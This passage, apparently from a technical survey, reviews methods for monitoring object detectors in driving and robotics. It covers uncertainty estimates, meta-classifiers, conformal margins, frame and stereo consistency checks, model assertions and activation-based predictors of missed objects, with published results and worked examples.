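Much of the evidence for these methods comes from tasks other than object detection. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues on locating object parts, in which the difference between the original and mirrored outputs correlated highly with the true error. They also cite a comparison of image classifiers in which ensembles performed strongly.

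If repeated runs disagree about a box, the output depends on details that should not matter. Agreement is weaker evidence that the box is correct, because detectors trained on the same images can share a mistake. If all of them have learned to box life-size cardboard figures as pedestrians, they will agree on the next one, and mirroring the image will not change the result. Networks are often confidently wrong on data unlike their training set, so a detector may confidently give an unknown object a known label. Ten full passes also take ten times the computation of one.

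Training the detector to predict its own uncertainty in a single pass takes less computation. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that outputs a variance *σ*² for each box coordinate. Up to a constant, the training loss for a coordinate is (error²/*σ*² + log *σ*²)/2. A large variance reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the logarithmic term, so the network learns to predict high variance where its errors tend to be large, such as on distant or half-hidden objects. This variance measures noise in the image and does not show whether the detector has seen such an object before.

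### A second model that judges each box

A monitor can learn from many signs of error at once. *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) trained a second model to predict whether each reported box was right, a task called meta-classification. The detectors it used, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, are now old, but the design is simple and needs no access to activations.

1. Run the detector on labelled images that it did not see in training.
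2. For each reported box, collect the overlapping candidates that duplicate removal deleted in its favour.
3. Compute a row of features. These include the box's score, class probabilities, position and size, the number of deleted candidates, and the mean, spread and extremes of their scores, positions and sizes. With *C* classes there are 46 + *C* features.
4. Label the row with the box's true IoU, and mark the box as correct if this is at least 0.5.
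5. Train one model to predict correct or false, and another to predict the IoU itself.
6. During use, compute the same features for each new box and apply the trained models. This step needs no ground truth.

The deleted candidates are useful because the detector usually produces many of them around a real object. On the driving dataset KITTI, the true IoU had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of candidates, 0.84 with the spread of their scores, and 0.82 with the box's own score. The best second model was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

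The table shows how well MetaDetect and a second model that used only the confidence score ranked correct boxes above false ones, measured by AUROC.

| Detector and dataset | Confidence threshold | Score only | MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.898 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.3 | 0.858 | 0.879 |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.5 | 0.848 | 0.861 |
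| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 10⁻¹² | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The first row is the best case; the average gain over all settings was 2.3 percentage points. The last row contains the paper's highest figure, but this is little evidence of MetaDetect's benefit, because at such a low threshold most boxes are obviously wrong and the score alone identifies them almost perfectly. Schubert and colleagues also suspect that this detector had overfitted its training images.

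Adding features from ten dropout runs to the YOLOv3 version brought no consistent improvement. The detector had dropout only immediately before its last layer, and its outputs varied little between runs. More dropout layers might have helped.

Some boxes that MetaDetect rated highly contained a real object of the right class but had a true IoU of 0 because the annotators had not labeled it. Some of MetaDetect's apparent errors were therefore labeling errors, as were some of TIDE's background errors.

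The method is harder to apply to newer detectors. YOLO26 in its default mode and most detection transformers have no list of deleted boxes, so a developer would have to find another way to group nearby low-scoring candidates.

*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) extended the idea by replacing the confidence threshold with a meta-classifier. The software keeps low-scoring boxes that it would normally discard, and the meta-classifier decides which of them to report. This could recover some of the objects that the detector confused with background.

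### Rejecting the whole image

A box may be doubtful because the whole image is unlike anything the detector can handle. In the self-aware detection task of Oksuz and colleagues, a detector must accept or reject each image as well as report calibrated boxes. One test set has 45,000 images with familiar classes, plus three copies of each corrupted by fog, blur, noise and similar effects at increasing severity. Another 110,000 images contain no object from a class the detector knows. The detector should accept the clean images and the two milder levels of corruption, and reject the images without known objects. It may accept or reject the most severely corrupted copies.

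They compute an image's uncertainty by subtracting each of the three highest box scores from 1 and averaging the results. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. This rule separated clean images from those without known objects with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 for four general-purpose detectors. Adding up the uncertainty of all boxes gave Faster R-CNN an AUROC of only 0.21, which they attribute to the many noisy boxes per image. The rule was weaker on everyday photographs of unknown objects (0.84 to 0.86) than on pictures of house numbers (above 0.99).

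The rule also needs a rejection threshold, and developers may have no unfamiliar images to set it with. Oksuz and colleagues made substitutes by blacking out the labelled objects in ordinary images.

Deformable DETR, the best detector on the general test, scored 43.5% overall. This score is the harmonic mean of 88.9% for accepting and rejecting images, 41.7% for the quality of its boxes on clean images and 29.6% for their quality on corrupted ones. The detector was far better at judging which images to reject than at detecting objects in the ones it accepted. Its calibration error on clean images was only 16.4%, so the low box quality there came mainly from missed objects, false detections and poor locations.

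A monitor can get a good rejection score without detecting missed objects. If the detector finds three clearly visible cars in a street scene but overlooks a pedestrian, the monitor gives the scene a low uncertainty, and accepting it is correct in this part of the task.

### Margins with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single estimate with a range that contains the true value at a chosen rate. Suppose a developer wants a range for each box's left edge that misses the true edge at most 10% of the time. The developer runs the detector on new labelled images, takes 99 detected objects, and sorts the distances between their predicted and labelled left edges. If the 90th smallest distance is 12 pixels, the range for every new box is the predicted edge plus or minus 12 pixels.

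This works because the next object's error, ranked together with the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, however the detector works.

If the range for each of a box's four edges fails 10% of the time, all four ranges are guaranteed to hold for only 60% of boxes, because in the worst case no two ranges fail on the same box. Guaranteeing 90% requires a failure rate of 2.5% per edge, which makes the ranges wider.

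In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), the detector's boxes fully contained 10.6% of the signals it detected. After the software added a margin meant to raise this to 90%, the boxes fully contained 92.1%.

Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, state that such a guarantee applies only to objects the detector has found. Suppose a detector finds 64.3% of the people in a set of images, as YOLOv8 did in the COCO test by Zimmermann and colleagues, and its boxes, with margins added, contain 90% of the people it finds. Then only about 58% of all the people are inside a box.

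The guarantee is also an average over all the data. If one object in seven appears at night, an overall rate of 90% could mean 95% by day and 60% at night. The guarantee also requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. It therefore doesn't apply when a margin calibrated on sunny streets is used in snow.

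Separate margins for each class give a stronger guarantee but require the right label. Timans and colleagues first find a set of labels that contains the true one at least 99% of the time, then use the widest margin in the set. If the set is "car" and "truck", with margins of 8 and 15 pixels, the box gets the 15-pixel margin. This extends the guarantee to detected objects with the wrong label. With 90% margins, the joint guarantee is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%, if the two steps fail independently.

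Fixed margins are too wide for easy objects and too narrow for hard ones. Ries and colleagues scaled the margins by the variance their detector predicts for each coordinate. On KITTI, this raised the mean IoU between the enlarged boxes and the labelled ones from 75.0% to 80.4%. The share of labelled boxes inside the ranges fell from 75% to 72%, still above the guaranteed 60%. The guarantee was that low because they allowed each coordinate to fall outside its range 10% of the time.

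They also tested a detector trained on one driving dataset, BDD, on another, CODA, and the guarantee still held. Both the calibration boxes and the test boxes came from CODA, so the experiment shows that recalibration works in a new place, but not whether a margin calibrated in one place holds when a vehicle moves to another.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to the confidence threshold. One version lowers the threshold until, on average, at most 2% of images have fewer reported boxes than labelled objects. On COCO, DETR then reported about 26 boxes per image. With a milder version, which measures the share of boxes missing, it reported about 19.

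This guarantee only counts boxes, so it can hold even when the detector misses objects. For example, three boxes on one car can make up for two overlooked pedestrians. The next step matches each labelled object to the nearest reported box, and several objects may share one. The enlarged box of a parked car could therefore count as covering an undetected pedestrian beside it. Andéol and colleagues also note that their method controls only recall and does not limit false detections.

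The size of the margin depends on the coverage required. DETR's boxes needed sides about 6% longer to cover 95% of the objects' area on average, but 58% longer to contain 95% of the objects completely. A planner that had to avoid the larger boxes would often treat the road as blocked.

### Estimating performance under current conditions

A monitor can also estimate how well the detector is working overall in current conditions, such as fog. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) use a single unlabelled image to predict a fixed detector's recall, precision and number of false detections per image at each confidence threshold.

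Researchers degraded labelled COCO images in 17 ways, including noise, blur, weather effects and compression, and ran an unchanged YOLOv10-Nano person detector on them. This gave them the detector's true performance curves for 18 conditions, including the clean images. They then trained a small network to predict the curves from the detector's activations on a single image. On new images, the predicted precision-recall curves were off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for a baseline that always predicted the average curve.

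The predicted curves can be used to choose a threshold for each image. A threshold tuned on clean images gave an average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.641 over the conditions. The adaptive thresholds gave 0.660, close to the 0.662 of the best possible threshold for each condition. But a single lower threshold for all images achieved about two thirds of that gain, with an F1 of 0.654. The adaptive method raised recall from 0.512 to 0.566, but it also more than doubled the number of false detections per image, from 0.148 to 0.327.

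The method's predictions can't yet be relied on to keep false detections under a set limit. When Becker and colleagues asked for the highest recall with at most 0.1 false detections per image, the uncorrected predictions led to more than that in about 10 of the 18 conditions. A correction fitted on validation images removed these violations, but only for conditions like those in training. On unseen combinations of degradations, the method had a lower average error than a lookup of stored curves, although the lookup was more accurate in 54% of cases. Gains on natural driving scenes were small.

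The curves describe a condition as a whole. Using one predicted threshold for every image in a condition worked just as well as choosing one per image. If the predicted recall in heavy blur is 0.5, there is good reason for a vehicle to slow down, since its detector overlooks about half the people in such images. But the prediction doesn't show whether the detector has overlooked someone in a particular image.

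### Objects without a box

Even a perfect check of the reported boxes cannot raise recall. In the earlier example with ten pedestrians, the detector reported eight boxes, six of them correct. A perfect monitor would reject the two false boxes and raise precision from 0.75 to 1. Recall would stay at 0.6, because the other four pedestrians have no box to check.

The scores of the other boxes do not help detect these misses either. In the lidar experiment by Yatbaz and colleagues, the highest score in a frame was worse than chance at predicting misses.

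## Finding missed objects by comparing frames and cameras

A missed object has no box in the current image, but the detector may have found it a moment earlier or in the image from a second camera. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) used these other detections to build a monitor for missed objects in driving video. When they released the paper as a preprint in 2017, they knew of no earlier automated method for finding the errors of object detectors in self-driving cars.

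Two images taken close together in time or space show almost the same scene, so a detector should report almost the same objects in both. When the detector reports a car in only one image, the monitor creates a hypothesis, a box where the detector may have missed a car. A second model then predicts whether the hypothesis is correct. During use, the monitor needs neither labels nor access to the detector's internals.

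### Carrying a box to another image

The temporal cue comes from comparing successive frames of a video. A tracker, a program that links the boxes of one object over time, follows each detected car into the next frame. If the detector reports a box in the same place, the tracker continues from that box. Otherwise, the tracker's own box becomes a hypothesis that the detector missed the car.

The stereo cue compares images that two side-by-side cameras took at the same moment. Nearby objects shift more between the two images than distant ones. The shift, called disparity, is *d* = *fB*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the cameras and *Z* the distance to the object. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car 20 metres away shifts by 17.5 pixels and a car 50 metres away by 7. Ramanagopal and colleagues measured the disparity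 with a standard algorithm that matches patches between the two images. Their software shifts each box the detector reports in one image by its disparity and checks whether the detector also found the car in the other image.

A carried box and a reported box match if their intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. Suppose both are 60 pixels wide and equally tall. If the carried box is 10 pixels off horizontally, the IoU is 50/70, or 0.71, and the boxes match. If it is 25 pixels off, the IoU is 35/85, or 0.41, and the monitor creates a hypothesis even though the detector found the car.

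### Filtering out faulty hypotheses

Hypotheses can be wrong for other reasons too. The tracker may drift onto the background or keep following a car after it disappears behind a lorry. The disparity may be wrong on a surface without texture. The original box may also have been a false detection. If the detector boxes a shadow as a car in one frame but not in the next, the tracker carries the box forward, and the result looks just like a missed car.

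Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 30). They computed 12 features for each hypothesis from the tracker and 11 for each hypothesis from the stereo images. They used ground truth to label which hypotheses were real misses, and the forest learned to predict these labels from the features.

For the temporal cue, the most useful features were the median overlap and the confidence of the overlapping tracks, followed by the position and size of the hypothesis. Track length mattered less. For the stereo cue, the overlaps, position and size mattered most.

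### Results on GTA and KITTI

The training data came from a video game engine, which produces exact labels automatically. The dataset, GTA, has 104 sequences with 80,655 labelled pairs of stereo images. The researchers trained the tracker and the random forest on 12 sequences and tested on the other 92. They then applied the same system, without retraining, to real driving video from KITTI. The objects were cars, including vans and trucks.

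The researchers tested three detectors: SSD, Faster R-CNN and RRC, the most accurate of the three. The table's first two result columns show each detector's own average precision. The last two show its F1 on KITTI before and after the researchers added the boxes that the monitor had flagged as missed cars.

| Detector | Confidence threshold | Average precision, GTA | Average precision, KITTI | F1 without monitor | F1 with monitor |
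|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 69.6% | 73.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| RRC | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 84.0% | 87.5% |

Faster R-CNN gained only 0.9 points, compared with 4.2 for SSD and 3.6 for RRC. It made many false detections with high scores, so its threshold had to be 0.98. Some of these may have passed the threshold and produced faulty hypotheses. The F1 test required only 50% overlap instead of KITTI's usual 70%, because carried boxes are often slightly misplaced. Some recovered cars would still count as errors under the 70% rule.

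The researchers also measured how well the random forest ranked real misses above faulty hypotheses. For RRC, its average precision was 0.93 on GTA and 0.94 on KITTI. The KITTI score is probably higher because GTA contains many small and heavily hidden cars, which the KITTI evaluation ignores.

As a baseline, they flagged every hypothesis without using the random forest. Both methods worked better with more accurate detectors, but the forest's advantage over the baseline shrank. This makes sense because a detector with few false detections gives the tracker few nonexistent cars to carry forward, so the disagreement alone is strong evidence of a miss.

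### What an average precision of 0.94 measures

The 0.94 measures how well the forest ranked the hypotheses it received. It excludes missed cars for which neither cue produced a hypothesis, so it does not mean that the monitor found 94% of the cars RRC missed.

Suppose a detector misses 100 cars, and the cues produce 60 hypotheses, of which 40 are real misses and 20 are false alarms. If the forest ranks all 40 real misses above the 20 false alarms, its average precision is a perfect 1.0. But the monitor still misses the other 60 cars, because the forest can only rank hypotheses that the cues have produced. Flagging all 60 hypotheses would find the same 40 cars with a precision of 40/60, or 0.67, so the forest helps only by removing false alarms.

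Ramanagopal and colleagues say that their method does not always find every mistake in an image. This also affects retraining, because training a detector normally treats every unlabelled part of an image as background. If the monitor finds two of three missed cars and the developer adds only those two as labels, the detector learns to ignore the third.

### How far the two cues overlap

For RRC on GTA, the temporal cue flagged 13,205 errors and the stereo cue flagged 8,572, with 2,637 in common. Together they flagged 19,140 errors, 45% more than the temporal cue alone. On KITTI, the temporal cue flagged 1,335 errors and the stereo cue flagged 1,509, with 493 in common, for a total of 2,351.

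The researchers conclude that the cues complement each other. If the detector misses a car in both cameras for one frame, the car can still have a track from earlier frames. A car that has just come into view has no track, but it may have a box in the other camera's image.

The true overlap is probably larger than in these figures. The researchers counted two flagged boxes as the same error only if their IoU was at least 0.7, and both cues place boxes imprecisely. If two 60-pixel boxes around the same missed car are offset by 15 pixels, their IoU is 45/75, or 0.6, so they count as two errors. In addition, some of the 19,140 flagged errors were not real misses.

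### Objects the detector never finds

Both cues need at least one image in which the detector found the object. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot flag an object the detector never finds.

If misses were independent, a detector would very rarely miss the same object in many consecutive frames. A detector that missed a pedestrian in 30% of frames at random would miss that pedestrian in ten consecutive frames with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue that misses in neighbouring frames are highly correlated. A dark car at long range looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next. Stereo cameras half a metre apart also capture similar images, so a detector will probably miss the same objects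 in both.

*Tracking the Trackers* (Leal-Taixé, Milan and colleagues, 2017) found that 18% of the pedestrian paths in a video tracking benchmark had no matching detection in any frame. Dropping the 10% of detections with the lowest confidence raised the share to 55%. The detectors were weak by current standards, and the labels included people who were completely hidden, so today's figures should be lower. Still, the increase shows that many people were detected only with low confidence.

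Current detectors can also miss an object for a long time. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues examined BEVFusion, a detector that combines lidar and cameras, in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026). In one recording, none of its boxes matched a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. In another, it missed the vehicle ahead for 38 frames, or 19 seconds at two frames per second. A box had to lie within 2 metres of the object's centre to match, so in some long misses the detector may have found the object but placed the box badly.

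A monitor could keep low-scoring boxes for the tracker and report them only if they persist. The tracker would then have more objects to follow, but also more false detections. *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026) tested a similar method on insects, raising the scores of boxes that earlier frames supported. This more than doubled the number of boxes and left mean average precision almost unchanged, at 0.8863 compared with 0.8866. The test images were also in the detector's training data, which left little room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on new video.

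*Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) reported a similar result after adding a tracker to a YOLO detector. The tracker helped when the detector found an animal once and then missed it in several later frames, but this seldom happened. Recall rose very slightly, and precision fell significantly because the tracker also followed false detections.

If an object has no box at all, a monitor needs other evidence. This can come from the detector's activations, which Yatbaz and colleagues follow over several frames, or from a different type of sensor. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, compares camera and lidar detectors.

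### Why look only for missed objects?

Ramanagopal and colleagues looked only for missed objects. They left false detections to later work, in which they planned to check whether the space inside a bounding box was empty. The usual argument for concentrating on misses is that a missed car can cause a collision, while a false detection only causes unnecessary braking. False detections may also seem less of a problem if they are rare or brief enough for a tracker to filter out.

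Results from Kaul and colleagues offer a test of these arguments, although their systems detect objects in three dimensions rather than in camera images. On nuScenes, the lidar detector CenterPoint produced 40,172 separate phantom cars and missed 3,554 real ones for at least part of their time in view. BEVFusion produced 3,440 phantoms and 3,865 misses. These counts include every box with a score above 0.1, and a stricter threshold would remove many phantoms. The number of false detections therefore depends on the detector and the threshold, and is not always small.

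Phantom objects can also persist. In one recording, a phantom vehicle stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Kaul and colleagues calculate that reacting to it would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h in total. Sudden braking can also be dangerous when another vehicle follows closely.

The argument about danger is stronger, since hitting a pedestrian is worse than stopping for nothing. It justifies looking for missed objects first, but if the monitor ignores phantoms, the vehicle will still brake too often. Comparing frames would not have exposed the 19-second phantom because the detector reported it consistently, just as it can consistently overlook a real car.

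### Model assertions

A simpler way to use the same evidence is to write rules for what a detector's output should look like over time. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) calls these rules model assertions. Each assertion is a short program that reads a model's inputs and outputs and scores how serious an apparent error is. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) classes these rules as consistency checks, along with methods that learn from data how boxes normally change between frames.

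Two of the assertions allow each object to appear or disappear only once within a time window of *T* seconds, which the developer chooses. The software gives each new box an identity and keeps it while the box persists.

- The "flicker" assertion flags an object that is present, then absent, then present again within the window. This usually means that the detector missed it in between.
- The "appear" assertion flags an object that is absent, then present, then absent again. This usually means that the detector reported something that was not there.

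Kang and colleagues ran an SSD detector on video from a street camera at night. For each assertion, they checked 50 random cases it had flagged. The detector was wrong in 96% of the flicker cases and 88% of the appear cases. With only 50 cases, the true figure for flicker could be between about 86% and 99%. They did not report recall, the share of the detector's errors that the assertions caught.

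Some of the flagged errors involved boxes with confidence scores in the top 6%, so a check for low confidence would have missed them. The flicker check took 60 lines of code, including shared functions, whereas Ramanagopal and colleagues had to train a tracker and a random forest.

The flicker rule cannot detect misses longer than its time window, *T*. If *T* is one second, a pedestrian who vanishes from the output for 0.3 seconds triggers a warning, but one who vanishes for three seconds does not. After the longer gap, the output looks as if one pedestrian had left the scene and another had arrived later. The short gaps that the rule catches are usually less dangerous than long ones. The rule also needs frequent frames. Kang and colleagues did not use it on nuScenes because two frames per second were too few.

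Other researchers developed formal languages for expressing more complicated rules precisely. *PerceMon* (2021) checks rules about boxes, classes, scores and timing while a system runs, and *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) checks recordings. Some rules in the 2022 paper rely on a tracker giving each object the same identity in every frame, which a missed detection can prevent. If the detector misses car 7 and the tracker gives it a new number when it reappears, a rule that car 7 must not vanish and return will not flag the miss.

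### Learning what normal tracks look like

A developer who writes rules by hand must foresee each kind of error. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a later system that replaces fixed rules with probabilities learned from existing labels. The developer only names the quantities to check, such as a box's volume or an object's speed, and Fixy learns which values are common.

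In the paper's example, a detector reports a truck in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the learned probabilities of these values are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the track's score is the average of their logarithms, (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = −1.17. A track whose volume doubled between frames would score much lower. To find detector errors, Fixy replaces each probability *p* with 1 − *p*, so the least probable tracks rank highest.

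On five scenes from the Lyft driving dataset, 82% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked cases per scene were real detector errors, compared with 42% when the researchers picked boxes with uncertain scores. They had already removed all errors that the flicker, appear and overlap assertions could find. Some of the remaining errors had scores as high as 0.95. These were wrong classes and poor locations, not missed objects.

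Fixy did find objects missing from human labels. If a detector reports a plausible object for several frames where the annotators drew no box, they may have overlooked it. In one 15-second scene, Fixy found 18 of the 24 objects that the annotators had missed completely. The company's audit had also missed one of them, a motorcycle visible for less than a second. As in the TIDE and MetaDetect studies, such gaps can make correct results count as errors. The GTA labels used by Ramanagopal and colleagues avoid this problem, but the KITTI labels may not.

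### Comparing views from a moving robot

A robot can get new views of a scene by moving. *Embodied Active Learning under Limited Annotation and Navigation Budget for Object Detection* (Crassous, Kabouri and colleagues, 2026) uses these views to decide which images people should label when a robot enters an unfamiliar building. After each step or turn, the software estimates which part of the scene is visible in both the old and new images. It then measures the discrepancy between them by counting, for each class, the objects in that part that the detector reported in only one image. If the detector reports an apple and a pot there before the step and only an apple after it, the discrepancy is 1.

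The robot steers towards places where it predicts high discrepancies. The software selects a varied set of high-scoring images from those collected, a person labels them, and the researchers retrain the detector. Each of the ten rounds in simulated houses allowed 400 moves and 20 labelled images. Under the same limits, this method gave higher final accuracy than the alternatives that chose images without using labels, such as selecting those with the most uncertain predictions. The researchers also tested it on a real four-legged robot.

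The score doesn't depend on where the boxes are. If the detector misses a real mug and reports a false one elsewhere in the shared area, both lists contain one mug and the discrepancy is 0. This matters little for choosing training images, because a person labels the whole image. A monitor that had to warn about the missed mug would also need to compare positions.

### Searching recordings

Most of these methods work best on recordings. Kang and colleagues used the flicker assertion to create training labels, filling each gap with a box estimated from neighbouring frames. They retrained SSD on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the assertion, and its mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without human labelling. They tested on video from the same camera on a different day, so part of the gain may come from adapting to that street.

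Ramanagopal and colleagues ran their monitor on unlabelled recordings from Oxford. It flagged 6,272 errors of the RRC detector in overcast weather and 5,798 in sunshine, in roughly equal numbers of images. Some junctions had about twice as many flagged errors per frame as others that looked similar, which suggests where developers should test more. But a low count does not prove that a junction is easy, because if the detector never finds the cars parked in a dark side street, the monitor flags no errors there.

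With a recording, the software can also run the tracker backwards. If the detector first finds a pedestrian in frame 20, a backward tracker can follow the person back to frame 5 and reveal 15 misses. A forward tracker can't flag any of them because it starts only at the first detection.

### Warning during use

Those early misses matter most for a moving car, because they delay its reaction. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) measured how long video detectors take to find an object after it appears in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*. Most of the methods they tested greatly increased the delay while hardly changing average precision. Comparing past frames cannot shorten this delay, but the stereo cue can if the detector finds the pedestrian in one of the two camera images, since both are available at once.

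When a detector loses an object it has already found, the temporal cue can flag the miss immediately, but the flicker assertion can flag it only when the detector finds the object again. Suppose a detector running at ten frames per second finds a pedestrian in frames 1 and 2, misses the person in frames 3 to 5 and finds the person again in frame 6. The temporal cue can flag the miss in frame 3, while the flicker assertion flags it in frame 6, after a car at 50 km/h has travelled another 4.2 metres.

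The temporal cue may be fast enough to use live. Computing the features and running the random forest took 5 milliseconds per frame, not counting the detector, tracker or disparity calculation. Kang and colleagues say they did not thoroughly test their assertions in real-time systems.

A live system also needs a rule for how long to keep a box that the tracker carries forward without support from the detector. Motro and Ghosh show how much the answer depends on whether misses are independent. In their example, based on KITTI, a tracker gives a car a 99.9% probability of existing, and the detector, which normally misses such a car 5% of the time, misses it three times in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability that the car still exists is 0.999 × 0.05³ / (0.999 × 0.05³ + 0.001), or about 11%, and the tracker would probably drop a real car. When Motro and Ghosh allow for a car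 becoming temporarily undetectable, the probability is still 87.5%.

*Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, keeps a box without a new detection for at most two consecutive frames, and only if the last real detection scored at least 0.5. In early tests, limits of five or eight frames lowered accuracy because boxes remained after their objects had moved or left. A car may need a longer limit than the most accurate one, since braking for an outdated box is usually less harmful than losing track of a pedestrian.

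Raising the number of consecutive misses a tracker tolerates only delays the loss of the object if the misses continue. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle and its tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor that warns at the first miss leaves 13 frames to prevent the crash, compared with five if it waits for the tracker to drop the vehicle.

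## Predicting missed objects from the detector's internal activations

When a detector misses an object, its activations may still contain signs of the object. Researchers have trained small networks to recognise these signs.

### The training recipe

Most of these monitors follow four steps, which *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) sets out for camera detectors.

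1. Divide the labelled images into three parts, for example 60%, 20% and 20%. Train the detector on the largest part, then freeze it so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run the frozen detector on the second part. For each frame, save the activations, compare the boxes with the ground truth, and mark the frame "error" or "no error".
3. Train a small network to predict the mark from the activations.
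4. Repeat step 2 on the third part and measure how well the small network predicts the marks there.

During use, the monitor takes the detector's activations for each new image and returns a suspicion score, without needing ground truth or changing the detector.

Step 2 needs images that the detector did not train on. A detector makes fewer mistakes on its training images, so the monitor would have too few errors to learn from, and those errors would be untypical. This leaves little labelled data for training the monitor, only about 1,500 of KITTI's 7,481 images.

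Error frames can also be rare. If 135 of 1,000 frames contain an error, a network that never warns is right on 86.5% of them. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore weight each class in training by *n*/(2*n*ᶜ), where *n* is the number of frames and *n*ᶜ is the number in that class. In this example, each error frame gets a weight of 3.7 and each error-free frame a weight of 0.58.

### Why activations can reveal a miss

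Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) observed in *Did You Miss the Sign?* that when a detector missed a traffic sign, some of its activations were usually still high at the sign's position. The early part of the network had responded to the sign, but the final scores were too low for the detector to output a box. This fits the finding by Miller and colleagues that detectors most often miss objects by mistaking them for background.

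Their monitor searches for such responses. It finds the highest activation at each position in one layer of the detector and outlines the regions where this value is high. It ignores regions where the detector has already reported a sign. For each remaining region, it records the highest value in each of 4,640 channels, the separate grids of activations that make up the layers. A small classifier then decides whether the region contains a missed sign or an "imposter", something else that raised the activations.

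The researchers trained the detector and the monitor on Belgian signs and tested them on Belgian and German signs. The table shows the share of the monitor's warnings that were correct when it caught 80% of the missed signs it could have caught.

| Test images | Normal | Simulated rain | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian | 90.0% | 89.1% | 76.5% |
| German | 90.8% | 83.0% | 79.3% |

On normal Belgian images, a separate image classifier that examined the detector's rejected candidate boxes reached only 49.0%. Lowering the confidence threshold was not a practical alternative either. The detector missed 25% of Belgian signs in normal conditions, 50% in rain and 60% in fog, and it would have had to accept every candidate box to reduce the rates in rain and fog to 25%.

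The 80% covers only missed signs that produced a region of high activation. The classifier never examined the others, so those misses did not count against the monitor. The average precision of Ramanagopal and colleagues, who compared frames and cameras, also leaves out misses that their method never examined. Traffic signs are also an easy case because they are designed to stand out. A pedestrian in dark clothes may produce a much weaker response.

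Activations also help predict which reported boxes are wrong. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), adding them to a model that already used the detector's outputs improved its ranking of wrong boxes in 15 of 16 conditions. But the predicted error probabilities became more accurate in only 4 of the 16, as measured by the Brier score, a common measure.

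### From single regions to whole frames

Later monitors mostly give one score to the whole frame. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) counts a frame as a failure if the detector's mean average precision on it falls below a threshold. The method summarises each channel in the last layer of the backbone, the part of the detector that turns the image into features, by its mean, maximum and standard deviation. A small network then predicts from these numbers whether the frame is a failure.

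They compared this with several other sources of evidence. The table gives the AUROC for each on KITTI and on BDD, a larger and more varied dataset, using a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone (a widely used 50-layer image network).

| Evidence | KITTI | BDD |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled activations of the detector | 0.846 | 0.795 |
| Features from a network trained to classify objects | 0.831 | 0.734 |
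| Features from a network trained to classify places | 0.823 | 0.744 |
| Mean confidence score | 0.358 | 0.665 |
| Number of boxes scoring above 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.363 |

The two outside networks had no access to the detector, so their features contain information only about the image. They still performed almost as well as the detector's own activations on KITTI. Much of what a frame-level monitor learns is therefore probably how difficult the scene is, rather than whether the detector has just missed someone in it. The detector's activations do add some information, especially on BDD. With a smaller backbone, they also clearly outperformed the outside networks on KITTI, scoring 0.902 compared with 0.851 for the better one.

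The AUROC of 0.110 in the last row means that the number of boxes ranks frames in nearly reverse order. Treating frames with few boxes as suspicious would give 0.890, which is better than the pooled activations. This is probably because Rahman and colleagues marked failures by average precision, which a single miss greatly reduces in a frame with only one or two objects. On BDD, the same reversal would give only 0.637.

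### A second network that looks for missed cars

A whole-frame score does not show where the missed object is. In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to draw boxes around the cars that a detector had missed. The network takes only the camera image as input, so it also works when the manufacturer keeps the detector's activations secret.

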